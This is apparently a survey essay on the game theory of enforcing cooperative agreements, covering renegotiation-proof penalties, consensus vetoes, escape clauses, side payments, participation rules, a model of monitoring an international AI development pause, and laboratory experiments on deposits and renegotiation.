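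In the four-party example, each party might have to destroy 7 after a shortfall. Suppose everyone expects that cancelling this penalty would end all future contributions. If they cancelled it, each party would keep 7 now but lose 6 a year from the following year, a loss worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today. If δ is at least 0.54, all four parties would rather carry out the penalty.

The parties' willingness to carry out the penalty depends on a second threat, which they would also want to cancel, because after letting everyone off they could simply agree to carry on. Tengelsen and colleagues require their agreements to be subgame-perfect, which still allows threats that harm everyone. Weak renegotiation-proofness rules out such threats. If the parties see only the total, a plan that deters all four from defaulting must leave all four worse off after a shortfall than after full contributions, so they would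 all agree to ignore the shortfall. The parties can therefore replace the budget breaker themselves only if something prevents them from agreeing to start again.

### Consensus and the freedom to redesign proposals

A punishment can also fail without everybody agreeing to cancel it. Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes unless somebody vetoes it. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) model this process and show how the freedom to make new proposals can undermine a threat.

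Members in their model can support a proposal, veto it or stand aside and let it pass. A member that opposes a proposal may still stand aside because a veto would damage future cooperation. If G is its immediate gain from a veto and L is the future loss, it stands aside when

0 < G ≤ βL,

where β is the discount factor multiplied by the probability that the relationship continues. A proposal can therefore pass without any active support. What can pass depends on the member least willing to allow it, however many others are opposed.

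To study punishment, van Elteren and Kleshnina model two members who take turns making proposals. A proposal with a "bite" of x gives x to the proposer and costs the other member x. Vetoing a proposal costs a member c. The two plan to make and accept demanding proposals. If either breaks this plan, they pass only "dead letters" from then on, which have no effect and give both members 0.

A member that keeps to the plan loses x on the other's turn and gains x on its own. When it is about to respond, these losses and gains are worth −x/(1 + δ) to it, so it will stand aside if x is at most c(1 + δ). If c is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the threat that agreements will become dead letters raises the largest x it will accept from 0.5 to 0.9.

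The threat fails if members can propose whatever they like. During the punishment, the next proposer can ask for 0.5 instead of offering a dead letter. The other member loses 0.5 whether it accepts or vetoes, and the punishment continues either way, so it may as well accept. The proposer gets 0.5 instead of 0, so it has no reason to follow the plan. This differs from renegotiation because the proposer can undermine the punishment even though the other member would have preferred the dead letter.

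Van Elteren and Kleshnina suggest three remedies. The rules could allow only the original demand and the dead letter, set a minimum bite for any proposal with real effects, or charge a member for departing from the prescribed proposal. Without such rules, the members can still agree in every round, but only on less demanding proposals, with a bite of at most 0.5.

In this model, whatever one member gains from a proposal the other loses, so there is no shared benefit like the one in a safety agreement. The model is more relevant to disputes over who bears a cost than to the value of the protection itself. But a safety agreement that suspends normal cooperation after a default could face the same difficulty if any party can propose a partial return to normal.

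### Learning agents and rarely tested threats

The next step was to test whether simple computer programs, or agents, would learn credible threats by trial and error. Each pair could make a modest proposal with a bite of 0.25 or a demanding one with a bite of 1. In the main setting, an agent gained 0.15 immediately by vetoing a demanding proposal. The first such veto limited the next proposal to the modest one, and another veto started a punishment phase. Each agreement during this phase had a 65 per cent chance of restoring normal play.

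One possible rule is to accept demanding proposals in normal play and veto them during punishment. If both agents follow it, the threat to veto is credible only when the probability of another round is between about 0.22 and 0.34. Above that range, an agent prefers to accept a demanding proposal during punishment because doing so may restore good relations. Raising the probability of another round can therefore weaken the threat as well as strengthen it.

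Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained 1,000 pairs of agents for two million rounds in each of 207 settings. They checked each pair's learned rules in two ways. The first check tested whether an agent could gain by departing from the usual course of play. The second also covered situations the pair rarely or never reached, including disputes. The table shows the results when the probability of another round was 23/24. The agents' starting values are their initial estimates of how much each action is worth.

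| Result | Starting values of zero | Positive starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds ending in agreement | 95.1% | 76.6% |
| Pairs passing the first check | 88.9% | About 86% |
| Pairs passing the full check | 0.3% | 38.0–39.3% |

Frequent agreement was therefore weak evidence that the threats behind it were credible. With starting values of zero, the agents spent only 0.1 per cent of the final training rounds in punishment, so they had little chance to learn how to behave in it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina caution that they have not isolated this as the cause. More experience did help, as 26 per cent of these pairs passed the full check when 100 of them were trained for 200 million rounds.

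In settings where the credible rule should have worked, agents did not learn it in any of 600 shorter training runs. When 600 pairs of agents started with the rule already in place, all of them abandoned it within 300 rounds, because they occasionally tried other actions and had only rough estimates of what each action was worth.

A further experiment forced trained pairs into disputes. After 100 disputes, 18.6 per cent of agents would still veto the proposal they themselves would make during punishment, compared with 38.8 per cent of agents trained for the same time without forced disputes. Counting only agreements would not have revealed this change, because in both groups a proposal passed with an agent standing aside in 83.6 per cent of rounds. The effect largely disappeared when the agents' starting values were positive.

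A different rule can remain credible when the interaction is likely to continue for a long time. During punishment, one agent keeps making demanding proposals and vetoes any demanding proposal from its partner, while the partner makes modest proposals and accepts demanding ones. As in the four-party example, the party that carries out the threat does not suffer from it. In some settings, up to 52.2 per cent of pairs learned roughly this division of roles, but at a continuation probability of 23/24, none of the 75 pairs that did so passed the full check.

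Van Elteren and Kleshnina studied pairs of very simple agents and did not fit the settings to any real institution. Their results are best taken as a warning that, after years of agreement, we may still know little about how parties would respond to a default.

### Decisions under the Antarctic Treaty

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also examined decisions at the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, where any Consultative Party present can block a substantive measure. From 1,595 working papers submitted since 1991, they selected 366 that proposed revising an existing arrangement or creating a new one. The meeting adopted 80 per cent of the revisions when first submitted (220 of 276), but only 38 per cent of the new proposals.

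The gap of 42 percentage points falls to 28 after adjusting for the period, the agenda route and whether the proposal concerned a particular site. The gap is smaller still when the parties have more time: among proposals that sought a formal instrument and had a clear later outcome, 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new proposals succeeded within two meetings. The adjusted difference was 10 points, though estimates from two alternative ways of matching or classifying the papers were consistent with no difference. New proposals may therefore take longer to succeed but be nearly as likely to succeed eventually.

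In the model, one explanation for the difference is that a revision may require only a little more than the parties have already accepted, and if it fails, the old arrangement can often stay in force. A new proposal may require much more, and if it fails, things stay as they were, which suits any party that opposes it.

But the adoption rates cannot show that this is the cause. The treaty's environmental rules require regular reviews of many management plans, which lead to routine revisions. New proposals may be broader or set precedents, and revisions can only concern something the parties have already accepted. Van Elteren and Kleshnina also noticed the pattern after assembling the records, so the comparison does not independently test their model. The records also do not show why each party let a proposal pass.

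In 2022, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, but the proposal could not go forward. In 2025, China co-proposed a revised management plan for one penguin colony while still opposing protection for the whole species. At the 2026 meeting, China again called species protection premature, and Russia supported it.

Weakening a proposal sometimes overcomes an objection. After China and Russia opposed the expansion of two protected areas in 2022, the United States restored the original boundaries and excluded the top 20 metres of the sea. The parties adopted the revised plan in 2024. A plan for protected areas off East Antarctica shrank from seven areas to three between 2012 and 2015, but it was still a draft in 2025.

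Even after parties adopt a measure, they may not carry it out. The meeting adopted measures on tourism insurance in 2004, environmental liability in 2005 and passenger landings in 2009, and none of them has entered into force.

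## Theory: second-best agreements

P is the largest penalty that survives renegotiation. When P is too small to enforce the first-best agreement, the parties can still choose how much to promise, whom to include and how long to bind themselves.

### How much to promise

In the four-party example so far, a party either contributed or did not. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that each party chooses an amount x, which costs it x²/2, and that each unit brings every party a benefit of 4. An extra unit costs about x, so each unit costs more than the last. A party acting alone stops at 4, where another unit would cost as much as the party gains from it. The four parties together gain 16 from each unit, so at the first best each party contributes 16.

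If the parties agree on x each, a defaulter does best to drop back to 4. It saves x²/2 − 8 in costs and gives up benefits of 4(x − 4), for a net gain of

(x − 4)²/2.

Suppose that any shortfall, large or small, costs the defaulter P. It keeps the agreement if its gain from default is no larger than P, so the parties can enforce any contribution up to

x = 4 + √(2P),

with 16 as the most they would want.

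| Penalty P | Enforceable contribution | Net result for each party | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 56 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 78 | 31% |
| 8 | 8 | 96 | 56% |
| 18 | 10 | 110 | 75% |
| 32 | 12 | 120 | 89% |
| 50 | 14 | 126 | 97% |
| 72 | 16 | 128 | 100% |

A quarter of the full penalty therefore secures three quarters of the gain, for two reasons. First, a contribution of 4 is each party's own best choice, so contributing slightly more barely lowers its payoff, and a small penalty is enough to enforce the increase. Second, the first extra units are the most valuable to the group. At a contribution of 4, another unit is worth 16 and costs 4, while near 16 it costs almost as much as it is worth.

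This result depends on each additional part of a contribution costing more than the last. In the original example, every part costs the same, so cutting the penalty from 6 to 3 halves both the contribution it can support and the gain.

Rising costs also limit the damage from renegotiation. Suppose the enforcer can take at most 18 and the parties split any savings equally. Renegotiation does not weaken a fine paid to the other parties, which supports a contribution of 10. It reduces the effective value of a fine that nobody receives by a quarter, to 13.5, which still supports a contribution of 9.2 and 68 per cent of the gain. It makes a group penalty completely ineffective, so each party contributes 4.

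Promising too much can be worse than promising too little. If the parties sign for 16 when P is 18, each gains 72 by dropping back to 4 and pays only 18. All four default and end up where they would have been with no agreement. Governments may sign such treaties anyway. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that politicians facing re-election tend to negotiate treaties that are more ambitious than they would otherwise want but may not be carried out in full.

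### Penalties proportional to harm

A fixed penalty is the same for a trivial shortfall as for a complete default, which many people would find unfair. Miettinen (2008), in *Contracts and Promises*, studies penalties based on "just deserts", which increase with the harm a breach does to the other party. In his two-party model, the penalty rises at least in proportion to the harm, so a tiny breach brings a tiny penalty.

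Such a penalty has to be larger in total to have the same effect. In the four-party example, a party that has promised 10 saves about 6 by withholding the last unit, so the penalty must be at least 6 per missing unit. At that rate, the penalty for dropping from 10 to 4 is 36, although a fixed fine of 18 would deter it. If no penalty can exceed 18, a strictly proportional one supports a contribution of only about 8.2, which brings 58 per cent of the possible gain instead of 75 per cent. The parties can avoid this loss by charging 6 per missing unit until the total reaches 18.

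Miettinen's main result concerns how the parties' contributions interact. Contributions are strategic substitutes if a party has less reason to contribute when the other contributes more, as when two laboratories run similar tests on the same system. They are strategic complements if the party then has more reason to contribute, as when a barrier is useful only if each party maintains its half.

When contributions are substitutes, more efficient agreements are harder to keep. Suppose two parties have the same costs as before, but each party's benefit from another unit is 12 minus half the total contribution. Acting independently, each contributes 6, while the first best is 8 each.

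| Agreed contribution | Saving from withholding the last unit | Harm to the other party | Penalty needed, as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

As the agreement becomes more ambitious, the temptation to withhold the last unit grows, while the harm from doing so shrinks. A penalty tied to harm therefore becomes weaker as the parties need it more. Miettinen suggests that in such cases penalties should not depend on harm, or should even fall as harm rises, but he recognises that this conflicts with ordinary ideas of justice.

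With strong enough complements, the harm from a breach also grows as the agreement becomes more ambitious. It can grow so fast that parties who would break a modest agreement would keep a more ambitious one. In that case, they would also keep the first-best agreement. Miettinen leaves groups of more than two parties for later research, partly because it is unclear how a penalty should combine the harm to several victims.

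### Escape clauses

The enforceable contribution also depends on a party's costs, which can change after it signs. Suppose hard times double the cost of contributing x, from x²/2 to x². A party in hard times would contribute 2 on its own, and it gains (x − 2)² by leaving an agreement that requires x. If it has promised 10, it gains 64 by defaulting, so a penalty of 18 will not deter it. With that penalty, it would contribute at most 2 + √18, or about 6.2, under the agreement.

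An escape clause lets a party contribute less in specified circumstances. The table compares several versions when P is 18.

| Terms | Contribution in normal times | Contribution in hard times |
|---|---|---|
| One obligation of 10 | 10 | 2, after paying the penalty of 18 |
| One obligation low enough to survive hard times | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Lower obligation if a party proves hardship | 10 | 6.2 |
| Lower obligation for a fee of 17.3, without proof | 10 | 2.8 |
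| Lower obligation for a fee of 12.4, without proof | 9 | 4.4 |

If the parties can prove hardship, the clause lets them keep the higher obligation in normal times without causing a default in hard times.

If they cannot prove it, the fee must be at least as large as what a party with normal costs would save by claiming hardship. It must also be low enough that a party in real difficulty prefers the clause to defaulting and paying 18. At a normal obligation of 10, only a very narrow range of fees meets both requirements, and the clause raises the contribution in hard times only from 2 to 2.8. Lowering the obligation to 9 makes false claims less tempting and allows a more useful clause. By the same arithmetic, accepting the lower obligation in return for a better clause benefits the group only if each party faces hard times at least about a third of the time.

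An escape clause is most useful for hardship that an outsider can confirm, such as a natural disaster. It is much less useful for political difficulty, which a government can easily exaggerate. If there is a fee for using the clause, it should go to the other parties, so that waiving it later cannot benefit everyone.

### Side payments between unequal parties

Costs can also differ permanently between parties. An equal obligation may then be too heavy for some and too light for others, and the parties may do better if some pay others to do more.

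Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, study this option for a large number of small countries. A country that makes an effort e and receives a payment t gets

t + αe + (1 − α)E − e²/(2θ),

where E is the average effort of all countries. The number α is the share of an effort's benefit that stays in the country making it, and a country with a higher θ has lower costs. Without an agreement, each country makes an effort of αθ, while the first best is θ. An outside agency can observe efforts and make payments, but the terms cannot depend on each country's costs, which may be private. The payments must balance, and if any country refuses to join, all of them go back to acting alone.

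The agreement then has to deal with two kinds of free-riding. Low-cost countries may join but pretend that their costs are high so that they can do less, and high-cost countries may refuse to join. Charging countries that make little effort discourages the pretence, but if the charge is too high, the countries with genuinely high costs will leave.

The first best is possible only if α is no larger than

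lowest θ / (2 × average θ − lowest θ).

If θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, this limit is 0.5. An agreement is easier when more of the benefit goes to other countries, because every country then has more to lose if the agreement collapses. Above the limit, the best agreement requires less of most countries than the first best does. High-cost countries pay into a common fund, which subsidises low-cost countries' efforts.

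Martimort and Sand-Zantman show that a menu of two options can come close to this agreement. When α is 0.65, their formulas give the following menu:

1. A country can pay 0.14 and continue as it would have done alone. The 30 per cent of countries with the highest costs choose this option.
2. A country can pay 0.52 and receive 0.35 for each unit of effort. The other 70 per cent choose this option and make their first-best effort.

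By the same formulas, this menu secures about 77 per cent of the possible gain, compared with about 92 per cent under the best agreement. The welfare figures printed in the 2013 version of the paper, which imply much larger losses, appear to be mistaken because they are lower than the welfare the formulas give for no agreement.

The menu is attractive because countries sort themselves, and nobody has to verify their costs. Its success depends heavily on how the others would respond if a country refused to join. Martimort and Sand-Zantman prove that if the others would carry on without it, no agreement can improve on acting alone. This result is extreme because each country in their model is too small for its absence to matter. At the other extreme, if the others would make no effort in response, the first best is always possible, but Martimort and Sand-Zantman regard this threat as unrealistic.

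Side payments also create a risk of default, because a country that has already made its effort may refuse to pay into the fund. In a version where the countries meet repeatedly and a refusal to pay ends cooperation, the limit on α falls from 0.5 to 0.44 if they value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. The parties could reduce this risk by collecting the payments before anyone makes an effort.

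### Minimum participation

A party that refuses to sign gains as much as one that signs and defaults, but it pays no penalty. If all four parties contribute 10, each ends with 110. If one stays out and the other three still contribute 10 each, the outsider contributes 4 and ends with 128.

A minimum participation rule makes an agreement void unless enough parties join. The Kyoto Protocol had such a rule, which Martimort and Sand-Zantman describe as requiring ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of worldwide emissions. In the example, the parties could require all four signatures. A single refusal would then leave every party with 56, so each should sign.

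As in the original example, the other three would be tempted to go ahead anyway, because each would then get 86 instead of 56. The rule may still work if the parties are unsure whether the others would respect it. A party that thinks there is a chance r that they will expects 128 − 72r from refusing. It will sign if this is no more than 110, which means r must be at least 25 per cent.

A lower threshold is more credible. Suppose the agreement needs only three signatures, and one of the three signatories considers leaving. If the other two go ahead without it, they will contribute 8 each and the party that left will get 88, only 2 more than the 86 it gets as a member. A small advantage of membership, such as access to the group's research, could outweigh that gain. But every party would prefer to be the fourth, which stays out and gets 128.

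| Agreement | Penalty required | Total for all four parties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 224 |
| Four parties contribute 8 each | 8 | 384 |
| Three parties contribute 10 each | 18 | 386 |
| Three parties contribute 12 each | 32 | 416 |
| Four parties contribute 10 each | 18 | 440 |

Adding a member can be worth more than raising each member's obligation. Four parties contributing 10 each do better than three contributing 12, even though the smaller agreement needs a much larger penalty. When penalties are weak, the parties should therefore be willing to lower the obligation to include a fourth member, provided that this persuades it to join. A lower obligation alone will not persuade it if the other three would go ahead anyway, because a party that refuses then gains (x − 4)²/2, which is positive for any obligation x above 4.

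### Duration and investment

The threat to abandon an agreement if a party refuses is weak because abandoning it would hurt the remaining parties. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) find that the remaining parties may want to carry out a milder threat, to sign only a short-term agreement.

In their model, countries choose both their emissions and how much to invest in green technology. If an agreement can fix both, at most three countries join. If it can fix only emissions, many more may do so. Harstad sets out the reasoning in his lecture notes:

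1. A country with good technology can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more in the next negotiation.
2. Countries therefore invest little when an agreement is about to expire. In a coalition of ten, each member lets its stock of green technology fall to a tenth of its earlier level by the time the agreement ends.
3. If all the expected members join, they sign a long agreement to avoid this problem.
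4. If one stays out, the others may sign for a single period and wait for it to return. They then invest little, which hurts the country that stayed out.

The threat is credible only if the remaining members would rather wait than sign a long agreement without the missing country. In a large coalition one absence makes little difference, so they may not wait. The country must also lose more from the drop in investment than it gains by staying out. Let r measure how quickly the cost of green technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy, and let δ again be the discount factor. A coalition of m countries, where m is more than three, can form if

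m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((r + δ)/(r + 1)))

and, when r is greater than δ,

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(r − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, these formulas allow up to 30 countries when r is 0.5 and up to 21 when r is 1, but only 4 when r is 2. The threat to invest little does less damage when green technology is expensive, because countries rely on it less.

For drafting, this result implies that an agreement that covers everything may attract fewer members than one that leaves investment to each party. The members must also set the duration after they know who has joined, because fixing it in advance returns the limit to three members. Even under good conditions, small coalitions remain possible, so a large one forms only if the parties expect it.

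The model assumes members keep to their emissions limits, so it covers refusal to join but not default. It is most relevant to safety agreements that set a verifiable standard and leave each party to develop its own means of meeting it. A laboratory that expected tougher demands once its methods improved would have a similar reason to delay improving them.

Another way to protect investment is to avoid expiry dates. An article from the University of Oslo reports Harstad's proposal that climate commitments should continue indefinitely but be open to frequent renegotiation, as in trade agreements. If talks fail, the old commitments stay in force. A country that has invested can meet them more cheaply, so its investment strengthens its bargaining position instead of weakening it. Renegotiation is useful here for updating future obligations, but the parties would still need to prevent it from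 cancelling penalties for past defaults.

### A pause whose enforcement weakens over time

A long agreement is less attractive when the threat behind it weakens each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for an agreement to pause development of the most advanced AI. It responds to proposals such as Plan A from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

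Gan's model has a leading country and a follower that begins six months behind. During a pause, both stop improving their systems but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development. If the other discovers this in time, it restarts too, and the two are back in a race.

The penalty for cheating is therefore the loss of the pause, and its strength depends on the chance of detection. The main example gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances undetected and 1.0 if they race. Monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which a discovery would still be useful. The chance of escaping detection for that long is e^(−mw), so a country will comply if

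2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw).

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, so a secret advance must have at least about a 32 per cent chance of being detected in time. Halving the available time doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from a pause instead of a race. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. Together, the two conditions require w to be at least 6.89 months.

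Gan measures w by how long the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. In the example, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. It falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring.

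#### What follows from the structure

Some of Gan's conclusions do not depend on these numbers. If the visible frontier stays frozen while the follower's research capacity keeps growing, the catch-up time must fall towards zero. If the value of the pause, the cost of monitoring and the response time also stay the same, there must be a last date on which the agreement can work. Cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a more valuable pause can only move that date later.

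The date depends on the model's inputs, and changing one input at a time gives very different results. The catch-up times are calibrated to the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
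| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control from a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| The leader's time to catch a secret advance by the follower is unchanged, but the follower's time to answer the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
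| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Verified safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's simulation, this research reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. He applies this reduction to the 10 per cent risk he assumed for the pause, which raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6 and reduces the time needed from 6.89 months to 5.44.

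Unlike the other dates, month 31.8 marks where the model stops applying, though cooperation does not necessarily fail then. The pause is due to end at month 36, and after month 31.8 it would end before a secret programme could catch up.

The assumed risks also matter. Gan's scenario implies an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, compared with the 40 per cent he uses in the main example. Under the scenario's risks, a country that discovered cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join the race. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

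#### How strong the deterrence is

Deterrence in this model means that a country does not gain on average by cheating. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, a secret advance would have about a 51 per cent chance of success under the most monitoring the countries would pay for. This may be too high for a government that worries its rival has misjudged the odds.

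Gan also treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In his calibration, however, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If only reaching that level first mattered, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive.

Gan leaves a further problem, renegotiation, unsolved. Once a secret advance is discovered, both countries would prefer returning to the pause, worth 2.5 before monitoring costs, to racing for 1.0. If they could return, a caught country would lose nothing and an uncaught one would get 3.2, so cheating would always be worthwhile. The model rules this out by assuming that a programme cannot stop once it has secretly resumed. If real programmes can stop, the agreement needs a penalty that the other country would want to enforce,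 such as a large deposit that it receives when an inspector proves the breach.

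## Laboratory experiments and simulations

The theory so far assumes that parties will cancel a penalty whenever enforcing it would hurt all of them. But someone who has paid 10 while a partner paid nothing may want to punish the partner, even if doing so also hurts them. People may also contribute when defaulting would earn them more. Experiments can measure both tendencies with people and small sums of money. Simulations can show which behaviour spreads when computer agents repeatedly face the same incentives.

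### Creating penalties by agreement

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave groups of four people the chance to create an organisation that would punish its own members for free-riding. The groups played 20 rounds, each with three stages:

1. Each player said whether they were willing to join.
2. The players learned how many were willing. The organisation came into being only if everyone who was willing then voted for it, and its members shared the running cost equally.
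3. All four players chose their contributions. A member who held anything back lost the same amount again as a penalty, while non-members faced no penalty.

In the four-party example, a member that withheld its contribution of 10 would lose 10, more than the 6 it gained by defaulting. Members could refuse to create the penalty but could not renegotiate it afterwards, because a central authority applied it automatically.

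If players care only about their own earnings, theory predicts that some will stay out and free-ride on the members, as in the four-party example. Kosfeld and colleagues prove that, in the most robust equilibrium, the organisation has the smallest membership that still leaves its members better off.

Kosfeld and colleagues ran two versions of the game, which differed in how much a contribution was worth to each player. By the final rounds, between 70 and 100 per cent of groups had an organisation, and on average about three quarters of the organisations included all four players. Compared with control groups that could not create an organisation, these groups contributed more, kept contributing for longer and ended up better off, even after paying for the organisation.

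Participants were very reluctant to create an organisation that left somebody out, even though its members would have earned more with it than without it. Participants' stated beliefs suggest that they rejected such organisations deliberately. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes and show that such a dislike can make full membership the only equilibrium in which an organisation forms.

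This supports the use of minimum participation rules. Many people in the laboratory carried out the threat to abandon an agreement unless everyone joined, even though that threat looked weak in theory. A party that expects the others to carry it out has more reason to join. However, groups sometimes rejected a worthwhile agreement and ended up with nothing.

Governments may reason similarly. Kosfeld and colleagues note that when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the Americans.

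Kosfeld and colleagues fixed the size of the penalty themselves. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let participants vote between informal punishment and a formal scheme whose terms the participants set. The formal schemes were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost.

Costly enforcement is harder to sustain. In experiments by McEvoy (2008) and his co-authors, coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for the enforcement meant to prevent this. Together, these two features reduced total contributions. Some members defaulted anyway, and the smallest coalition worth forming became larger. In the four-party example, three members gain 2 each, so if enforcement cost each of them 3, the agreement would need all four. Average contributions rose significantly when a coalition could form only if everybody joined. Full membership also helped in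 Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment.

### Deposits and shared bills

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested a deposit scheme similar to Gerber and Wichardt's. Their scheme took effect if enough participants joined and paid. Members decided only whether to join and what to contribute, so they could not waive a defaulter's penalty.

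*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) reports from a later experiment that deposits can increase contributions without a strong regulator. The agreements remained highly effective when participants were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Even deposits too small to deter default were useful, which Cherry and McEvoy attribute to the deposits helping participants coordinate.

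This last result is surprising if parties care only about money. With a deposit of 3 in the four-party example, a party still gains 3 by defaulting, whatever the others do. But some people are willing to contribute as long as others do too, and a paid deposit is evidence that the others intend to contribute. A weak penalty may therefore achieve more than the theory of second-best agreements implies.

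Pieters (2019), in *Essays on Cooperation*, cites Fischbacher and Gächter's finding that people only partly match others' contributions, so cooperation declines over time. A small deposit that works in the first year of a safety programme could therefore fail in the fifth.

Parties can also reduce the temptation to default by sharing costs. In *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, Spadoni, Buso and colleagues let participants decide whether and when to join a partnership whose members split the cost of their contributions equally. Suppose three of the four parties in the example form such a partnership. Each contribution still costs 10, but each partner pays only 3.33 of it and receives a benefit of 4, so partners gain by contributing even without a penalty.

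| Number of partners | Each partner's share of the cost of one contribution | Benefit to each partner | Does contributing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | Yes |

This arrangement resembles a fine paid to the other parties, because a partner that contributes nothing must still help pay for what the others contribute. It should therefore survive renegotiation too. However, the partners must be able to prove what each spent, and the fourth party can still gain by staying out.

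Theory predicts that partners in Spadoni and colleagues' game will contribute fully and outsiders will contribute nothing, but some outsiders did contribute, and some partners contributed less than the full amount. The partners' behaviour is more worrying for anyone designing an agreement, because the rule was supposed to make full contribution worthwhile for them.

### Reopening the terms

Pieters's own experiment comes closer to the problem of renegotiation. Pairs of people repeatedly paid for a joint project under a standing rule for dividing the cost. Either person could reopen the rule, but bargaining was costly for both.

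Bargaining costs give a non-binding rule some force, because a party will reopen it only if it expects to gain more than it spends on bargaining. In principle, the parties could strengthen the rule by threatening to stop cooperating for a while with anyone who reopens it for a small gain, but this threat is not renegotiation-proof in Pieters's model. He also tries punishments that favour the injured party, as Farrell and Maskin recommend, but the punished party would not go along with them, because it can gain more from breaking the rule again than it would lose from another period of punishment.

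#### The experiment

Pieters ran six sessions at the University of Hamburg between December 2016 and February 2017. His text reports 162 participants, but the session totals and the number of projects both imply 168. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned between €9.10 and €19.70. In the main part, they made decisions in 15 periods and changed partners after every five.

Each project cost 100 units of experimental money, at 24 units to the euro. Each partner had 90, so neither could pay for the project alone. The rule required them to pay 50 each. Some participants always received 90 from a completed project. The others received 50, 70, 110 or 130 with equal probability, and both partners knew the amount before making any decisions.

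If either partner reopened the rule, both had to decide whether to renegotiate. If both agreed, each paid a bargaining cost of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the round, and a computer divided the cost of the project so that both made the same profit. If either refused, the project was cancelled and both kept their 90.

The table shows the results when the bargaining cost is 5, partner A has a fixed revenue of 90 and partner B's revenue varies.

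| B's revenue | A's result under the rule | B's result under the rule | Result for each after renegotiation | Who gains by reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130 | 90 | 105 | B, by 15 |
| 70 | 130 | 110 | 115 | B, by 5 |
| 110 | 130 | 150 | 135 | A, by 5 |
| 130 | 130 | 170 | 145 | A, by 15 |

Renegotiating always costs the pair 10 in total, so one partner gains at the other's expense. The injured partner can punish this only by refusing to renegotiate, which cancels the project. But cancelling also leaves the injured partner worse off, so theory predicts that nobody will refuse.

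#### What the participants did

Of 1,260 possible projects, the pairs completed 596 under the rule and 496 after renegotiating, and did not complete the other 168. Participants kept to the rule 87 per cent of the time when reopening it would not have increased their earnings, and 27 per cent of the time when it would have.

Most people accepted a partner's decision to reopen the rule. But participants who had wanted to keep it refused a renegotiation that would have earned them money about 15 per cent of the time. Those who had chosen to reopen it themselves refused only 7 per cent of the time. A minority therefore carried out a threat that is not credible in theory. Pieters thinks they acted on impulse, not to teach their partners a lesson.

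Even occasional refusals can protect an agreement if its collapse would be expensive. Suppose a partner who tries to renegotiate always has a 15 per cent chance of being refused. When B's revenue is 110, A would get 135 if the renegotiation succeeded and 90 if it failed. That averages about 128, less than the 130 A gets under the rule, so A does better by keeping the rule. When B's revenue is 70, B would get 115 or 90, an average of about 111, so reopening is still slightly better for B than the 110 it gets under the rule. When B's revenue is 50, B loses nothing if it is refused, because it would get 90 under the rule anyway.

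This may help explain one of Pieters's main results. In pairs like the one in the table, participants with fixed revenue kept to the rule 35 per cent of the time when reopening would have paid, compared with 23 per cent for their partners. Pieters attributes the difference partly to the risks each side faced and partly to a greater concern for total earnings when earnings are high. Another possibility is that participants with fixed revenue gained from reopening only when the project was especially valuable, so they had more to lose from a refusal.

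In a second part of the experiment, participants could pay to have the rule. In theory, risk-averse people should value the rule less if their own revenue varies, because a fixed division leaves them to bear that variation alone. Pieters found no evidence that they did.

Other experiments also suggest that people keep agreements more often than theory predicts. Pieters cites studies by Irlenbusch, by Ben-Ner and Putterman, and by Kessler and Leider, in which people often chose to enter non-binding agreements and were likely to honour them even when they could have gained by breaking them. Those people had made the agreements themselves, whereas Pieters imposed the rule on his participants. Hoppe and Schmitz's hold-up experiment also produced encouraging results.

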